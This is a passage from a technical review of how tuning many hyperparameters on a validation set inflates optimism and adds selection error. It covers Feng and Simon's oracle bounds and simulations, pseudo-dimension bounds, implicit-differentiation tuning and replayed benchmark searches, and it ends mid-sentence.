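$$r(\hat\lambda)-r^\circ\;\le\;\frac{2}{n_V}\sum_{i\in V}\varepsilon_i\,\big[p_i(\hat\lambda)-p_i(\tilde\lambda)\big]$$

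Statisticians call this the basic inequality. Its left side is the extra error due to selection, and its right side is a noise term that is large only if the search found predictions that differ from the oracle's in the same direction as the noise.

If the analyst had fixed λ̂ in advance, the noise term would average zero, with a standard deviation of 2σD/√n_V, where D is the root-mean-square distance between the two sets of predictions. But the search may select a λ with an unusually large noise term, so the proof needs a limit that holds for every λ at once. A grid over the hyperparameter space with about n points along each axis has about n^J points. Because predictions change smoothly with λ, every setting gives nearly the same predictions as a nearby grid point. As with a finite list, the largest noise term grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of points, and that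 logarithm is about J log n. The noise term is therefore at most about D√A, where A is of order σ²J log n/n_V.

The distance D is at most √r(λ̂) + √r°, because one can travel from one set of predictions to the other by way of the true means. So

$$r(\hat\lambda)-r^\circ\le\sqrt{A}\,\Big(\sqrt{r(\hat\lambda)}+\sqrt{r^\circ}\Big)$$

Dividing both sides by the bracket leaves √r(λ̂) ≤ √r° + √A. Squaring gives r(λ̂) ≤ r° + A + 2√(A r°), whose right side has the three terms of the theorem.

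The geometric mean covers the case where two models are almost equally far from the truth but in different directions. D is then large, and the noise strongly influences which one is selected. This cannot happen in the linear approximation, where the reachable predictions form a flat surface. There, D² is at most r(λ̂) − r°, so a model whose predictions are far from the oracle's must also have a clearly higher risk. The basic inequality then gives a selection cost of at most A, without the geometric mean.

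### How a small selection cost can accompany a large gap

For new responses at the same inputs, the expected optimism gap equals the expected value of the noise term in the basic inequality. The selection cost is at most the noise term, so the expected selection cost is at most the expected gap. But the selection cost does not bound the gap. In the earlier example with 100 equally good classifiers, the selection cost was zero, so an oracle inequality alone would not have revealed the gap.

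The proof bounds the noise term, so it also bounds the expected gap to the same order as the error that tuning adds on new data. But the gap on a single validation split can be much larger than expected, because the noise in that split may happen to be small, which lowers the validation error of every setting by the same amount. With normal noise, this shift has a standard deviation of σ²√(2/n_V), or 0.1σ² for 200 observations. In the linear approximation, tuning eight hyperparameters on those 200 observations gave an expected gap of 0.08σ². An analyst could easily observe a gap of 0.18σ², even though tuning added only about 0.04σ² to the error on new data.

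### Parametric and nonparametric models

How much the tuning terms matter depends on how fast the oracle risk falls as the data grow. For a parametric model of the right form with a fixed number p of coefficients, least squares has a risk of about pσ²/n_T, so each extra coefficient adds σ²/n_T. Each extra hyperparameter adds risk on the order of σ²/n_V, ignoring the logarithm. Feng and Simon (2020), in *An Analysis of the Cost of Hyperparameter Selection via Split-Sample Validation*, the journal version of the paper, conclude that adding a hyperparameter is roughly equivalent to adding a parameter to the model. But the comparison depends on the sizes of the two splits. With 90 training and 30 validation observations, one hyperparameter would add about as much risk as three coefficients.

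A nonparametric model, such as a smooth curve of unknown shape, becomes more flexible as the sample size n grows. Its risk falls more slowly than 1/n, so the extra risk from tuning can become negligible by comparison. If the curve is known only to have a bounded slope, the best attainable risk is of order n^(−2/3).

The table compares a 20-coefficient regression with such a curve, each with one hyperparameter. It uses n for the size of each split and sets every constant and the noise variance to one, so the percentages are useful only for seeing the trend.

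| Observations in each split | 20 coefficients: oracle risk | Both tuning terms, as a share of it | Curve: oracle risk | Both tuning terms, as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 71% | 0.046 | 199% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 114% | 0.0022 | 108% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 152% | 0.0001 | 51% |

As the data grow, the share falls towards zero for the curve but rises for the regression, only because of log n. Without the logarithm, the regression's share would stay constant, as it does in the linear approximation, so the rise probably comes more from the bound than from tuning.

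In the nonparametric case, the number of hyperparameters J can even grow with the sample, and the tuning terms remain negligible as long as J log n/n_V falls faster than the oracle risk. For the curve in the table, J must grow more slowly than n^(1/3)/log n. This expression grows slowly and equals only about seven at a million observations.

### Ridge, elastic net and additive models

Applying the theorem to penalised regression requires showing that the fitted weights do not jump when a penalty parameter changes. Feng and Simon showed this for several families of penalties.

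Ridge regression with a separate penalty for each group of variables is the simplest case. Suppose the training criterion is half the mean squared error plus, for each group j, λ_j/2 times the sum of its squared weights. Let θ̂_j be the fitted weights of group j and λ_min the smallest penalty allowed. Differentiating the condition for the minimum shows that the fitted weights move by at most ‖θ̂_j‖/λ_min per unit change in λ_j, so a larger minimum penalty makes them less sensitive to changes in λ_j.

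The lasso is harder to analyze because its penalty has a kink at zero, so the fitted weights have no derivative at some settings of λ. The elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the lasso, which makes the training criterion curve upward in every direction and gives it a single minimum. As λ changes, a weight may stop at zero or move away from it, but it doesn't jump, so the Lipschitz condition still holds.

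An additive model with J curves and a roughness penalty for each has J hyperparameters. If every curve has a bounded second derivative, the risk is of order n^(−4/5) for estimating one curve and Jn^(−4/5) for estimating all of them. Tuning adds a term of order J log n/n. The ratio of this term to the estimation risk is of order (log n)/n^(1/5), which does not depend on J and tends to zero. For large enough samples, giving each curve its own penalty therefore increases the risk by only a small fraction.

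The sample may need to be very large. With all constants set to one, the ratio falls below one only at about 330,000 observations. Smoother curves are easier to estimate, so the oracle risk falls faster and it takes more observations for the error added by tuning to become small relative to it. Feng and Simon say that their result encourages the development of methods with many penalty parameters. The rates support this for big datasets, but they don't show what happens with a few hundred observations.

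### Cross-validation

The second theorem in the 2019 paper extends the bound to K-fold cross-validation. It bounds the average risk over new inputs, whereas the first theorem uses the average over the validation inputs. It applies to the average of the K models fitted at the chosen λ, not to the usual single model refitted to all the data.

Averaging simplifies the theory. Squared error is convex, so the error of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average error of the K predictions. A guarantee for the refitted model would require a further assumption about how adding back the left-out data changes the fit.

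Feng and Simon built on *Oracle inequalities for cross-validation type procedures* (Lecué and Mitchell, 2012), which proved oracle inequalities for cross-validation under convexity assumptions and applied related procedures to choosing the lasso's penalty from the data. Feng and Simon's extended bound multiplies the oracle risk by a factor slightly above one, as in the second bound for finite lists. It holds only if the tails of the loss meet certain conditions and the smoothness factor C(x), which now varies across K training sets, is rarely large.

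### Where the bound stops being informative

The constant c is unknown in practice, so an analyst cannot calculate the extra error from tuning by putting the sample sizes into the formula. The 2017 example had 31 penalties and 120 tuning observations, 30 of them used for validation, so J log n/n_V is about 5. Even with c equal to one, the theorem would allow extra error of about five times the noise variance. The large gap in that example is therefore consistent with the theorem, which does not guarantee that the extra error from tuning was small there.

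The bound also depends on the smallest allowed penalty, λ_min. The ridge calculation has λ_min in the denominator, so the fitted weights may change very quickly when the penalties are tiny. This has little effect on the bound if λ_min shrinks like a power of n, because the smoothness factor enters only through its logarithm. With 1,000 observations, log(n/λ_min) is 13.8 when λ_min is 0.001 and 20.7 when it is 0.000001, so a penalty a thousand times smaller increases the logarithm by only half. If λ_min shrinks exponentially in n, the logarithm grows in proportion to n, and J log(n/λ_min)/n_V no longer falls as the data grow.

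A hyperparameter that changes the fitted model abruptly, such as a random seed or the number of variables in best subset selection, violates the smoothness condition. If it has only a few values, the bounds for finite lists still apply.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the search finds the global minimum of the validation error. The basic inequality relies on λ̂ having a validation error no higher than the oracle's. If the search stops at a setting whose validation error is higher than the oracle's by τ, adding τ to the right-hand side weakens the guarantee. The selected model isn't necessarily worse, because the bound only describes the worst that an incomplete search could do. It cannot show whether stopping short of the minimum helps.

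### Bounds without smoothness

A newer line of theory, called data-driven algorithm design, does not require the smoothness condition. It treats each dataset as one instance of a wider problem. The analyst has N instances, each with its own training and validation data, and looks for the single hyperparameter setting with the lowest average validation error, to use on future instances from the same source.

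The central quantity is the pseudo-dimension. Given a set of instances and a validation-error threshold for each, every hyperparameter setting produces a pattern of errors above and below the thresholds. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of instances for which, with suitable thresholds, the settings can produce every possible pattern. N instances have 2^N possible patterns, so a list of 1,000 settings has a pseudo-dimension of at most nine. A continuous hyperparameter can also have a finite pseudo-dimension, even though it has infinitely many values.

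Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, quote the standard guarantee, which David Pollard proved in 1984. If the losses lie between −H and H, the selection cost is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once N reaches the order of

$$\frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\big(\text{pseudo-dimension}+\log(1/\delta)\big)$$

Halving ε therefore takes four times as many instances.

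The main task is to bound the pseudo-dimension. *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks* (2025) gave the first such guarantees for tuning a single hyperparameter of a neural network. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, extended the theory to several hyperparameters. They also removed the requirement that the training and validation objectives be identical, which for ridge regression would have meant using the same data for both.

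Their results cover training criteria made up of polynomial pieces, such as the lasso's, where the absolute value follows one straight line above zero and another below it. Nguyen and Nguyen then tightened the bounds and constructed difficult cases showing that the bounds' dependence on the number of pieces, the number of boundaries between them and the degree of the polynomials is optimal or nearly optimal. For the group lasso with a separate weight for each group, the tighter bounds reduced the required number of instances by a factor equal to the number of hyperparameters, which is 30 for 30 groups, ignoring constants.

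Although N counts datasets, these worst-case bounds also apply to an ordinary validation split if the fitted model is unique. They hold for any source of instances, including one that always supplies the same training set and a single new validation observation, in which case N equals n_V. The resulting bound is weaker than Feng and Simon's because it shrinks only as 1/√n_V, but it still holds when the validation error jumps as the hyperparameters change.

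The number of hyperparameters does not determine the pseudo-dimension by itself. The elastic net has two hyperparameters, yet the best earlier worst-case bound for tuning it on T datasets was of order √(d/T), where d is the number of predictor variables. Balcan, Goyal and Sharma (2025), in *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks*, explain that no bound for all distributions can avoid this dependence on d. They obtained a better one by assuming that the observations within each dataset are independent draws from a well-behaved distribution, such as one with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. If each dataset has n training observations and n is at least of order d + log T, the bound falls to the order of

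$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{T}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With 400 predictors, 100 datasets and at least a few hundred training observations in each, the older expression equals 2, which is useless for losses between zero and one, while the new one is between 0.1 and 0.2 at δ = 0.1. Two penalty parameters can thus be cheap or expensive to tune, depending on the data.

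## Simulations with two to 101 penalty parameters

The theoretical bounds are too loose for estimating the harm from tuning 31 penalties on 30 validation observations, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Feng and Simon's experiments depend on calculating the gradient of the validation error with respect to dozens of penalties.

### Computing the gradient

E_V(θ) is the validation error of a model with weights θ, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training criterion with respect to the weights. When everything is smooth, one step of the search goes as follows.

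1. Fit the model at the current λ to get the weights θ̂.
2. Differentiate the condition for the minimum, that the training criterion has zero slope with respect to the weights. For λ_j this gives

$$H\,\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial\lambda_j}+\nabla P_j(\hat\theta)=0$$

3. Solve for the movement of the weights: ∂θ̂/∂λ_j = −H⁻¹∇P_j(θ̂).
4. Apply the chain rule. The slope of the validation error with respect to λ_j is the slope of E_V with respect to the weights, multiplied by the movement of the weights:

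$$\frac{\partial E_V}{\partial\lambda_j}=-\nabla E_V(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla P_j(\hat\theta)$$

5. Move each λ_j a small distance in the direction that lowers the validation error, and return to the first step.

Mathematicians call this implicit differentiation, because it finds the slope of θ̂ without a formula for θ̂ itself.

Ridge regression with one weight θ minimizes ½Σ(y − xθ)² + ½λθ² on the training data. If Σx² = 8 and Σxy = 20, the minimum satisfies (8 + λ)θ̂ = 20, so the fitted weight θ̂ is 2 at λ = 2. Differentiating this condition with respect to λ gives θ̂ + (8 + λ)(dθ̂/dλ) = 0, so dθ̂/dλ = −2/10 = −0.2 at λ = 2.

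Suppose that on the validation data Σx² = 4, Σxy = 6 and Σy² = 10. Half the squared validation error is then ½(4θ² − 12θ + 10), which equals 1 at θ = 2. Its slope with respect to θ is 4θ − 6 = 2. By the chain rule, its slope with respect to λ is 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4, so a heavier penalty would reduce this error. A step size of 5 raises λ from 2 to 4, which lowers θ to 1.67 and half the squared error to 0.56. Further steps approach the minimum of 0.5 at λ = 5.33, where θ is 1.5.

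That weight, 6/4, is the one least squares would give on the validation data alone. With one penalty for one weight, tuning the penalty on the validation data can set the weight anywhere between zero and 2.5, its value without a penalty.

Adding penalties takes little extra computation. The equation Hv = ∇E_V has to be solved only once, because the slope for each λ_j is then just −v · ∇P_j. Estimating the same slopes by changing each λ_j and refitting would take one additional fit per penalty. However, each fit has to be accurate, because the calculation assumes that the weights are exactly at the minimum.

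### Penalties with kinks

The lasso penalty is not differentiable at zero, where most of the fitted weights lie, but a small enough change in λ almost always leaves the same weights at zero. Feng and Simon therefore hold those weights at zero and differentiate only with respect to the others, where the penalty is smooth.

For the elastic net, let X_A contain the training columns of the variables with non-zero weights β̂, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the lasso and ridge parameters. The weights move by

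$$\frac{\partial\hat\beta}{\partial\lambda_1}=-(X_A^\top X_A+\lambda_2 I)^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat\beta),\qquad \frac{\partial\hat\beta}{\partial\lambda_2}=-(X_A^\top X_A+\lambda_2 I)^{-1}\,\hat\beta$$

The matrix to invert has one row per non-zero weight, so differentiating a model with hundreds of variables takes little computation if the model uses only a few of them.

The same idea works for other penalties. In the group lasso, a group whose weights are all zero drops out of the calculation. The validation error then has zero slope with respect to that group's penalty parameter, so gradient descent doesn't change the parameter unless changes in the others bring the group back. In an additive model with the kinked roughness penalty that Feng and Simon used, the straight stretches of each fitted curve stay straight.

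Their theorem requires three conditions to hold at almost every λ. The minimum must stay within the same set of smooth directions when λ changes slightly, the criterion must have continuous second derivatives along those directions, and H must be invertible there. A small fixed ridge penalty ensures that H is invertible. For the elastic net, the first condition holds because its weights are known to move along straight segments as the penalties change. For the group lasso and the additive model, Feng and Simon thought this condition probably held but could not prove it.

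The search could still run into trouble if the best λ tended to lie exactly at a kink, where a variable enters or leaves the model. Feng and Simon checked this for a lasso with 100 variables, 40 training observations and 30 validation observations. In 500 runs, the λ with the lowest validation error was never at a kink.

### The 2017 experiments

Feng and Simon ran every simulation thirty times, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2. Nelder-Mead, Spearmint and grid search each got 100 fits per run. Gradient descent stopped once a step improved the validation error by no more than 0.0005, which took between 13 and 40 fits on average in the main experiments. Grid search always tuned a pooled version with two penalties. With more than 40 penalties, only gradient descent tuned the un-pooled version, because Spearmint could not handle that many and Nelder-Mead performed poorly.

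The elastic net simulation had only two penalty parameters. It used 250 correlated variables, 15 of them relevant, with 80 training and 20 validation observations.

The additive model had 24 penalty parameters. Each of its 23 variables had its own curve and roughness penalty, and one more penalty, shared by all the curves, could remove a curve altogether. The only three nonzero curves were a fast wave, a straight line and a slower wave. The simulation used 100 training, 50 validation and 50 test observations.

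The example with 600 variables and 31 penalties was the smallest of three sparse group lasso experiments. The second had 900 variables in 60 groups, which gave 61 penalties, and the third had 1,200 variables in 100 groups, which gave 101. In all three, fifteen variables in three of the groups were relevant, and the numbers of training, validation and test observations were the same.

Matrix completion fills in a table from a few known entries. The table here had 60 rows and 60 columns, with 120 entries for training and 60 for validation. The model combined 12 groups of row features and 12 groups of column features with a simple pattern of interactions, and had 25 penalties.

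The table gives average errors, with standard errors in brackets, and the optimism gap.

| Problem | Penalties | Solver | Validation error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 2 | Gradient descent | 4.92 (0.41) | 5.44 (0.20) | 0.52 |
| | 2 | Nelder-Mead | 4.87 (0.40) | 5.50 (0.19) | 0.63 |
| | 2 | Spearmint | 5.15 (0.41) | 5.76 (0.22) | 0.61 |
| | 2 | Grid search | 5.15 (0.44) | 5.47 (0.19) | 0.32 |
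| Additive model | 24 | Gradient descent | 23.87 (0.97) | 26.10 (0.86) | 2.23 |
| | 24 | Nelder-Mead | 27.94 (0.90) | 28.73 (0.90) | 0.79 |
| | 24 | Spearmint | 27.91 (1.80) | 34.02 (1.59) | 6.11 |
| | 2 | Nelder-Mead | 28.86 (1.04) | 29.97 (0.96) | 1.11 |
| | 2 | Spearmint | 29.18 (1.07) | 30.09 (1.08) | 0.91 |
| | 2 | Grid search | 28.71 (0.97) | 29.42 (0.96) | 0.71 |
| Sparse group lasso, 600 variables | 31 | Gradient descent | 18.88 (0.78) | 38.92 (1.47) | 20.04 |
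| | 31 | Nelder-Mead | 47.78 (2.25) | 49.45 (1.43) | 1.67 |
| | 31 | Spearmint | 25.91 (1.44) | 53.18 (1.54) | 27.27 |
| | 2 | Gradient descent | 46.82 (2.21) | 49.33 (1.36) | 2.51 |
| | 2 | Nelder-Mead | 46.37 (2.24) | 48.95 (1.35) | 2.58 |
| | 2 | Spearmint | 45.70 (2.32) | 49.35 (1.56) | 3.65 |
| | 2 | Grid search | 47.23 (2.26) | 50.01 (1.40) | 2.78 |
| Sparse group lasso, 900 variables | 61 | Gradient descent | 18.78 (1.25) | 41.88 (1.51) | 23.10 |
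| | 2 | Gradient descent | 45.71 (2.26) | 50.31 (1.93) | 4.60 |
| | 2 | Nelder-Mead | 44.95 (2.24) | 50.18 (1.82) | 5.23 |
| | 2 | Spearmint | 49.59 (2.27) | 56.54 (2.14) | 6.95 |
| | 2 | Grid search | 45.70 (2.27) | 51.34 (1.86) | 5.64 |
| Sparse group lasso, 1,200 variables | 101 | Gradient descent | 17.91 (1.44) | 47.47 (2.00) | 29.56 |
| | 2 | Gradient descent | 50.46 (2.30) | 57.02 (1.94) | 6.56 |
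| | 2 | Nelder-Mead | 49.92 (2.33) | 55.46 (1.89) | 5.54 |
| | 2 | Spearmint | 49.70 (2.26) | 56.51 (2.16) | 6.81 |
| | 2 | Grid search | 50.00 (2.16) | 57.14 (2.18) | 7.14 |
| Matrix completion | 25 | Gradient descent | 0.63 (0.04) | 0.67 (0.04) | 0.04 |
| | 25 | Nelder-Mead | 0.76 (0.04) | 0.74 (0.04) | −0.02 |
| | 25 | Spearmint | 0.65 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.04) | 0.09 |
| | 2 | Gradient descent | 0.70 (0.04) | 0.71 (0.04) | 0.01 |
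| | 2 | Nelder-Mead | 0.71 (0.04) | 0.71 (0.04) | 0.00 |
| | 2 | Spearmint | 0.73 (0.04) | 0.74 (0.04) | 0.01 |
| | 2 | Grid search | 0.71 (0.04) | 0.72 (0.04) | 0.01 |

These figures come from the March 2017 manuscript. The journal version, *Gradient-based Regularization Parameter Selection for Problems With Nonsmooth Penalty Functions* (2018), has the same main conclusion, that using more penalty parameters and tuning them with Feng and Simon's method can lower the error on new data.

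The table omits the row for gradient descent on the additive model with two penalties because the numbers in the manuscript's appendix are almost certainly a copying error. They are exactly the same as those for 24 penalties, including the average number of fits.

### Two penalties against 31

Gradient descent tuned 31 penalties and grid search tuned two, so comparing their results changes both the number of penalties and the solver. Feng and Simon also ran gradient descent on the pooled, two-penalty version, so the appendix results allow a comparison with the same solver.

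With 600 variables, going from two penalties to 31 lowered gradient descent's validation error by 27.9, from 46.8 to 18.9, and its test error by 10.4, from 49.3 to 38.9. Just over a third of the apparent improvement was therefore real, and the other 17.5 widened the gap between validation and test error. The manuscript doesn't report standard errors for the gaps, but if validation and test errors vary independently from run to run, the standard error of this widening is about 3. Extra penalties can clearly make validation error much more optimistic, even when they improve the model, as they did here.

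Spearmint's gap also widened, from 3.7 to 27.3, but its test error rose from 49.4 to 53.2. The additive model followed the same pattern, with Spearmint's test error rising from 30.1 to 34.0 when the number of penalties went from two to 24. Each increase is only about two standard errors. Still, one evidently can't tell from the gap whether the extra penalties helped. Spearmint had a larger gap than gradient descent in all three un-pooled problems where both were used, even though its validation error was higher, which doesn't fit the early-stopping explanation well.

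Nelder-Mead hardly used the extra penalties. Adding penalties cannot raise the minimum achievable validation error, yet Nelder-Mead's average validation error was 47.8 with 31 penalties and 46.4 with two. The gap between its validation and test errors stayed around two points because it barely fit the extra penalties to the validation data, and its accuracy did not improve.

### From 31 to 101 penalties

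Gradient descent's gap grew from 20.0 with 31 penalties to 23.1 with 61 and 29.6 with 101. Its test error stayed 9 to 11 points below that of the pooled grid search. At first sight, the three gaps seem to measure directly how the gap grows with the number of penalties.

But the number of variables also doubled over the same range from 600 to 1,200, and the average group shrank from 20 variables to 12. The relevant variables made up a smaller share of the total, which made the problem harder. Gradient descent's gap with only two penalties grew too, from 2.5 to 4.6 to 6.6, so about four of the 9.5 points of growth appeared without any extra penalties.

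The un-pooled gap exceeds the pooled gap by 17.5, 18.5 and 23.0. The rise of 5.5 from first to last is roughly one standard error, again assuming independence, so it could easily be noise. In these simulations, the evidence that the gap is larger with 31 penalties than with two is much stronger than the evidence that it is larger with 101 than with 31.

Using test error in place of the noise variance, the optimism identity gives a rough estimate of degrees of freedom, which also grows slowly. The table gives this estimate for gradient descent in every un-pooled problem and for the elastic net.

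| Problem | Penalties | Validation observations | Gap as share of test error | Approximate degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 2 | 20 | 10% | 1 |
| Additive model | 24 | 50 | 9% | 2 |
| Matrix completion | 25 | 60 | 6% | 2 |
| Sparse group lasso | 31 | 30 | 51% | 8 |
| Sparse group lasso | 61 | 30 | 55% | 8 |
| Sparse group lasso | 101 | 30 | 62% | 9 |

For the elastic net, additive model and matrix completion, the gaps are less than two standard errors from zero, so the estimates of 1 and 2 are very uncertain. Even so, 24 or 25 penalties in those problems produced a much smaller gap than 31 did in the sparse group lasso. Those problems had about twice as many validation observations per penalty, which would explain some of the difference. The rest presumably depends on how much the penalties can change the predictions.

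For the additive model, Feng and Simon listed the average values of five of the 24 penalties. Gradient descent ran from two starting points, one of which set every roughness penalty to 1. On average, the roughness penalties finished at 0.40 for the fast wave, 1.01 for the straight line, 0.86 for the slower wave and 1.04 for one of the zero curves. Of these, only the penalties for the two waves had moved much from 1. The search seems to have changed a few penalties and left the others roughly where they began, although averages can hide movements in opposite directions. The changes were sensible, since the fast wave needed the lightest roughness penalty. With Nelder-Mead, the averages for the same penalties were all between 0.90 and 1.01.

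The starting points also matter because the validation error can have several local minima, and both gradient descent and Nelder-Mead can converge to a poor one. In a smaller additive model with 15 variables, Feng and Simon tried 16 combinations of starting values. The results varied with the starting point for both solvers, but the best validation error found stopped improving after a few starts. On average, gradient descent reached a lower validation error than Nelder-Mead.

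### A test with 327 penalties

Feng and Simon also used real gene expression data from 127 people, 85 with inflammatory bowel disease and 42 healthy. They divided about 20,000 genes into 326 sets by position in the genome and gave each set its own penalty, making 327 penalties including the lasso. In each of ten random splits, they tuned the penalties by five-fold cross-validation on 50 people and tested the model on the other 77.

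The un-pooled model classified 89.5% of the test group correctly (standard error 0.9), against 86.9% for the pooled model (standard error 1.7). Feng and Simon call the difference significant. The published standard errors alone don't establish that, since the difference is only about 1.4 times the combined standard error, though a comparison within each split might be more precise. The ten splits also reuse the same 127 people, so their results aren't independent. The un-pooled model used far fewer genes, an average of 56 instead of 215.

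Feng and Simon did not report the cross-validation error, so this result shows only accuracy, and the gap between cross-validation error and test error is unknown. They also tuned the 327 penalties by gradient descent but the two penalties on a five-by-five grid. Still, having more than six penalties per person in the tuning data did not ruin the model's accuracy.

### Changing only the number of penalties

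Feng and Simon (2019) ran a cleaner experiment to test their bound on the extra error from selecting hyperparameters. They kept the data and model the same and varied only how many penalties could be tuned independently.

The simulations used an additive model with eight curves, each with its own roughness penalty. Forcing some penalties to be equal reduced the number of free ones from eight to four, two or one. Each simulation used 200 training and 200 validation observations, was repeated forty times, and searched for the penalties with a general-purpose minimiser from three starting points. Because the true curves were known, the extra error from selecting the penalties could be measured directly at the validation inputs, using each model's squared distance to the truth.

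In one simulation, all eight true curves were the same wave. Separate penalties then barely help, because the same amount of smoothing suits every curve. The oracle risk should stay about constant as the number of separate penalties grows, and any extra error comes from tuning.

The extra error from selecting penalties rose with the number of free penalties. Feng and Simon regressed the logarithm of this error on the logarithm of the number of penalties, which gives a slope of one if the two are proportional. The slope was 1.00 (standard error 0.15) with two, four and eight penalties, and 1.45 (standard error 0.14) when they added the runs with one penalty. They took the steeper slope as a sign that their bound may be too loose for a single penalty.

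A simpler explanation is that the regression uses logarithms. In the linear approximation, the selection cost is σ²/n_V times the sum of J squared standard normal variables, so its average is exactly proportional to J. With J = 1, however, the cost is often so close to zero that its logarithm is a large negative number, which lowers the average logarithm for the single-penalty runs. A regression on logarithms would then have a slope of about 1.54 with those runs and 1.32 without them, even though the average cost grows linearly.

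The observed 1.45 agrees well with 1.54. The observed 1.00 is about two standard errors below 1.32, so the effect of tuning may have grown a little more slowly than the number of penalties. Both results are still consistent with an effect that grows roughly in proportion to the number of hyperparameters, at least up to eight.

In the other simulation, the eight curves were waves of different frequencies, the highest about 3.6 times the lowest. Letting the penalties differ now lowered the oracle risk, because each curve could be smoothed by a suitable amount. The oracle risk fell faster than the extra risk from selecting the penalties rose, so the selected model got closer to the truth as the number of penalties increased.

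The two 2019 simulations show that tuning each extra penalty adds error, and that separate penalties are worth this added error only if the curves really differ. The 2017 sparse group lasso experiments could not separate these two effects. They favoured separate penalties, since only three groups mattered and all the others needed removing. However, the 2019 simulations had at least 25 validation observations per penalty, so they don't show how much error tuning adds when there is only one. They also measured the error added by selection and not the optimism gap.

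### Overfitting with three hyperparameters

A search over far fewer than 31 hyperparameters can also make the model worse. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tracked the test error throughout the search rather than only at the end.

They used kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities between a new example and each training example. One hyperparameter sets the strength of the ridge penalty. Each input variable also has its own hyperparameter, which controls how quickly similarity falls as two examples move apart along that variable. The simulated data had two input variables, so there were three hyperparameters. The examples came from four round clusters, two per class, which overlapped enough that even the best possible classifier would be wrong 12.38% of the time.

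Cawley and Talbot first checked that the model was suitable by training it on 4,096 examples and tuning its hyperparameters on the true test error. Its error rate was 12.50%, almost the lowest possible, so any serious failure on small samples would come from the fitting or the tuning, not from a limit of the model family.

They then generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples and tuned the hyperparameters on each by minimising the squared error in four-fold cross-validation. Averaged over the datasets, the cross-validation error fell at every step of the search. The true test error also fell at first, but began to rise slowly after about 30 to 40 steps.

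This rise is overtuning, averaged over the datasets. It was small, since the averages Cawley and Talbot plotted all lie between about 0.20 and 0.23. On one of the individual datasets they plotted, overtuning was much worse, and stopping the search early would have given a better model.

Cawley and Talbot's explanation concerns the variance of the cross-validation error. The expected squared error of such an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Bias or noise that all settings share doesn't affect which one has the lowest estimated error, but noise that differs between settings can. Analysts often recommend leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time, because it is almost unbiased. Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance is at least as important for choosing a model.

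They also examined thirteen standard benchmark datasets with between 140 and 1,300 training examples. The effect of overfitting the selection criterion was often about as large as the difference in performance between learning algorithms, so one algorithm could appear better than another only because its hyperparameters were tuned differently.

### Millions of hyperparameters

Neural networks can have far more hyperparameters. In *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019) tuned networks with millions of weights and millions of hyperparameters. In one application, they tuned millions of regularisation hyperparameters. In another, the hyperparameters were the weights of a second network that altered the training examples. In a third, they were the individual features of a small artificial training set, chosen so that a network trained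 on it would do well on the validation data.

The gradient calculation is the same as for ridge regression, but H now has millions of rows and columns, and inverting it exactly is out of the question. Lorraine and colleagues replace the inverse with the first terms of a series:

$$H^{-1}= I+(I-H)+(I-H)^2+\dots$$

For a single weight with H = 0.5, the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2, the correct inverse. Four terms give 1.875. The series converges only if H is suitably scaled, and in practice the step size provides this scaling. Each further term requires multiplying a vector by H, which software can do without storing the matrix. Lorraine and colleagues proved that stopping after a fixed number of terms is equivalent to tracing the effect of λ through the same number of training steps near the optimum. Tracing those steps directly would take more memory with each step, whereas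 the series takes the same amount however many terms it has.

They also avoid training the network to completion each time the hyperparameters change. The algorithm takes some training steps, updates the hyperparameters once, and continues training from there. This requires only a few times the memory and computation of ordinary training. Lorraine's thesis, *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024), includes the method and gives the same estimate.

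Computation is therefore no longer the main obstacle to tuning a huge number of hyperparameters, but a shortage of validation data may be. With a million hyperparameters and 10,000 validation examples, J/n_V is 100, which makes Feng and Simon's bound useless.

The one-weight ridge example suggests what can happen when a linear model has many uncorrelated predictors and a separate ridge penalty for each weight. The search can set each weight independently to any value between zero and its unpenalised estimate. The training data determine only the sign and maximum size of each weight, and the validation data determine its actual size. Tuning the penalties is then much like fitting the weights a second time, so the validation split has to be large enough to fit them.

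Lorraine and colleagues found the same need in their experiments. A common rule is to reserve 10% of the data for validation, then optionally refit the model on all the data after the search for a slight gain. This worked well with few hyperparameters but failed with many. They then needed a large validation split, which left fewer examples for training the weights. Refitting on all the data became vital for good test performance because it trained the weights on the validation examples too.

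## Re-analyses of recorded hyperparameter searches

Most of the simulations used artificial data and a few models. The best evidence on real data comes from recorded searches. Benchmark projects often publish a validation score and a test score for every setting they tried, so other researchers can replay the searches without training any models.

To replay a search, the analyst goes through its settings in order and looks up the test error of each one that had the lowest validation error so far. If one of these settings has a higher test error than an earlier one, the search has overtuned. The original search never used the test scores, so they can reveal overtuning that the validation scores don't.

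### How often searches overtune

Schneider and colleagues replayed searches from seven collections.

| Collection | Learning algorithms | Tasks | Settings per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | A neural network with two hidden layers | 4 regression datasets | 62,208 |
| LCBench | A neural network with narrowing layers | 35 classification datasets | 2,000 |
| PD1 | Large image and language networks, among others | 18 deep-learning tasks | At least 1,300 |
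| Reshuffling | 4 | 10 binary classification datasets | 500 |
| WDTB | 8 | 45 datasets | About 400 |
| TabRepo | 9 | 175 datasets | 30 or more |
| TabZilla | About 20 | 176 classification datasets | About 29 |

The tasks measure error on different scales, so Schneider and colleagues divide the overtuning by the largest improvement that any leader made on the first setting:

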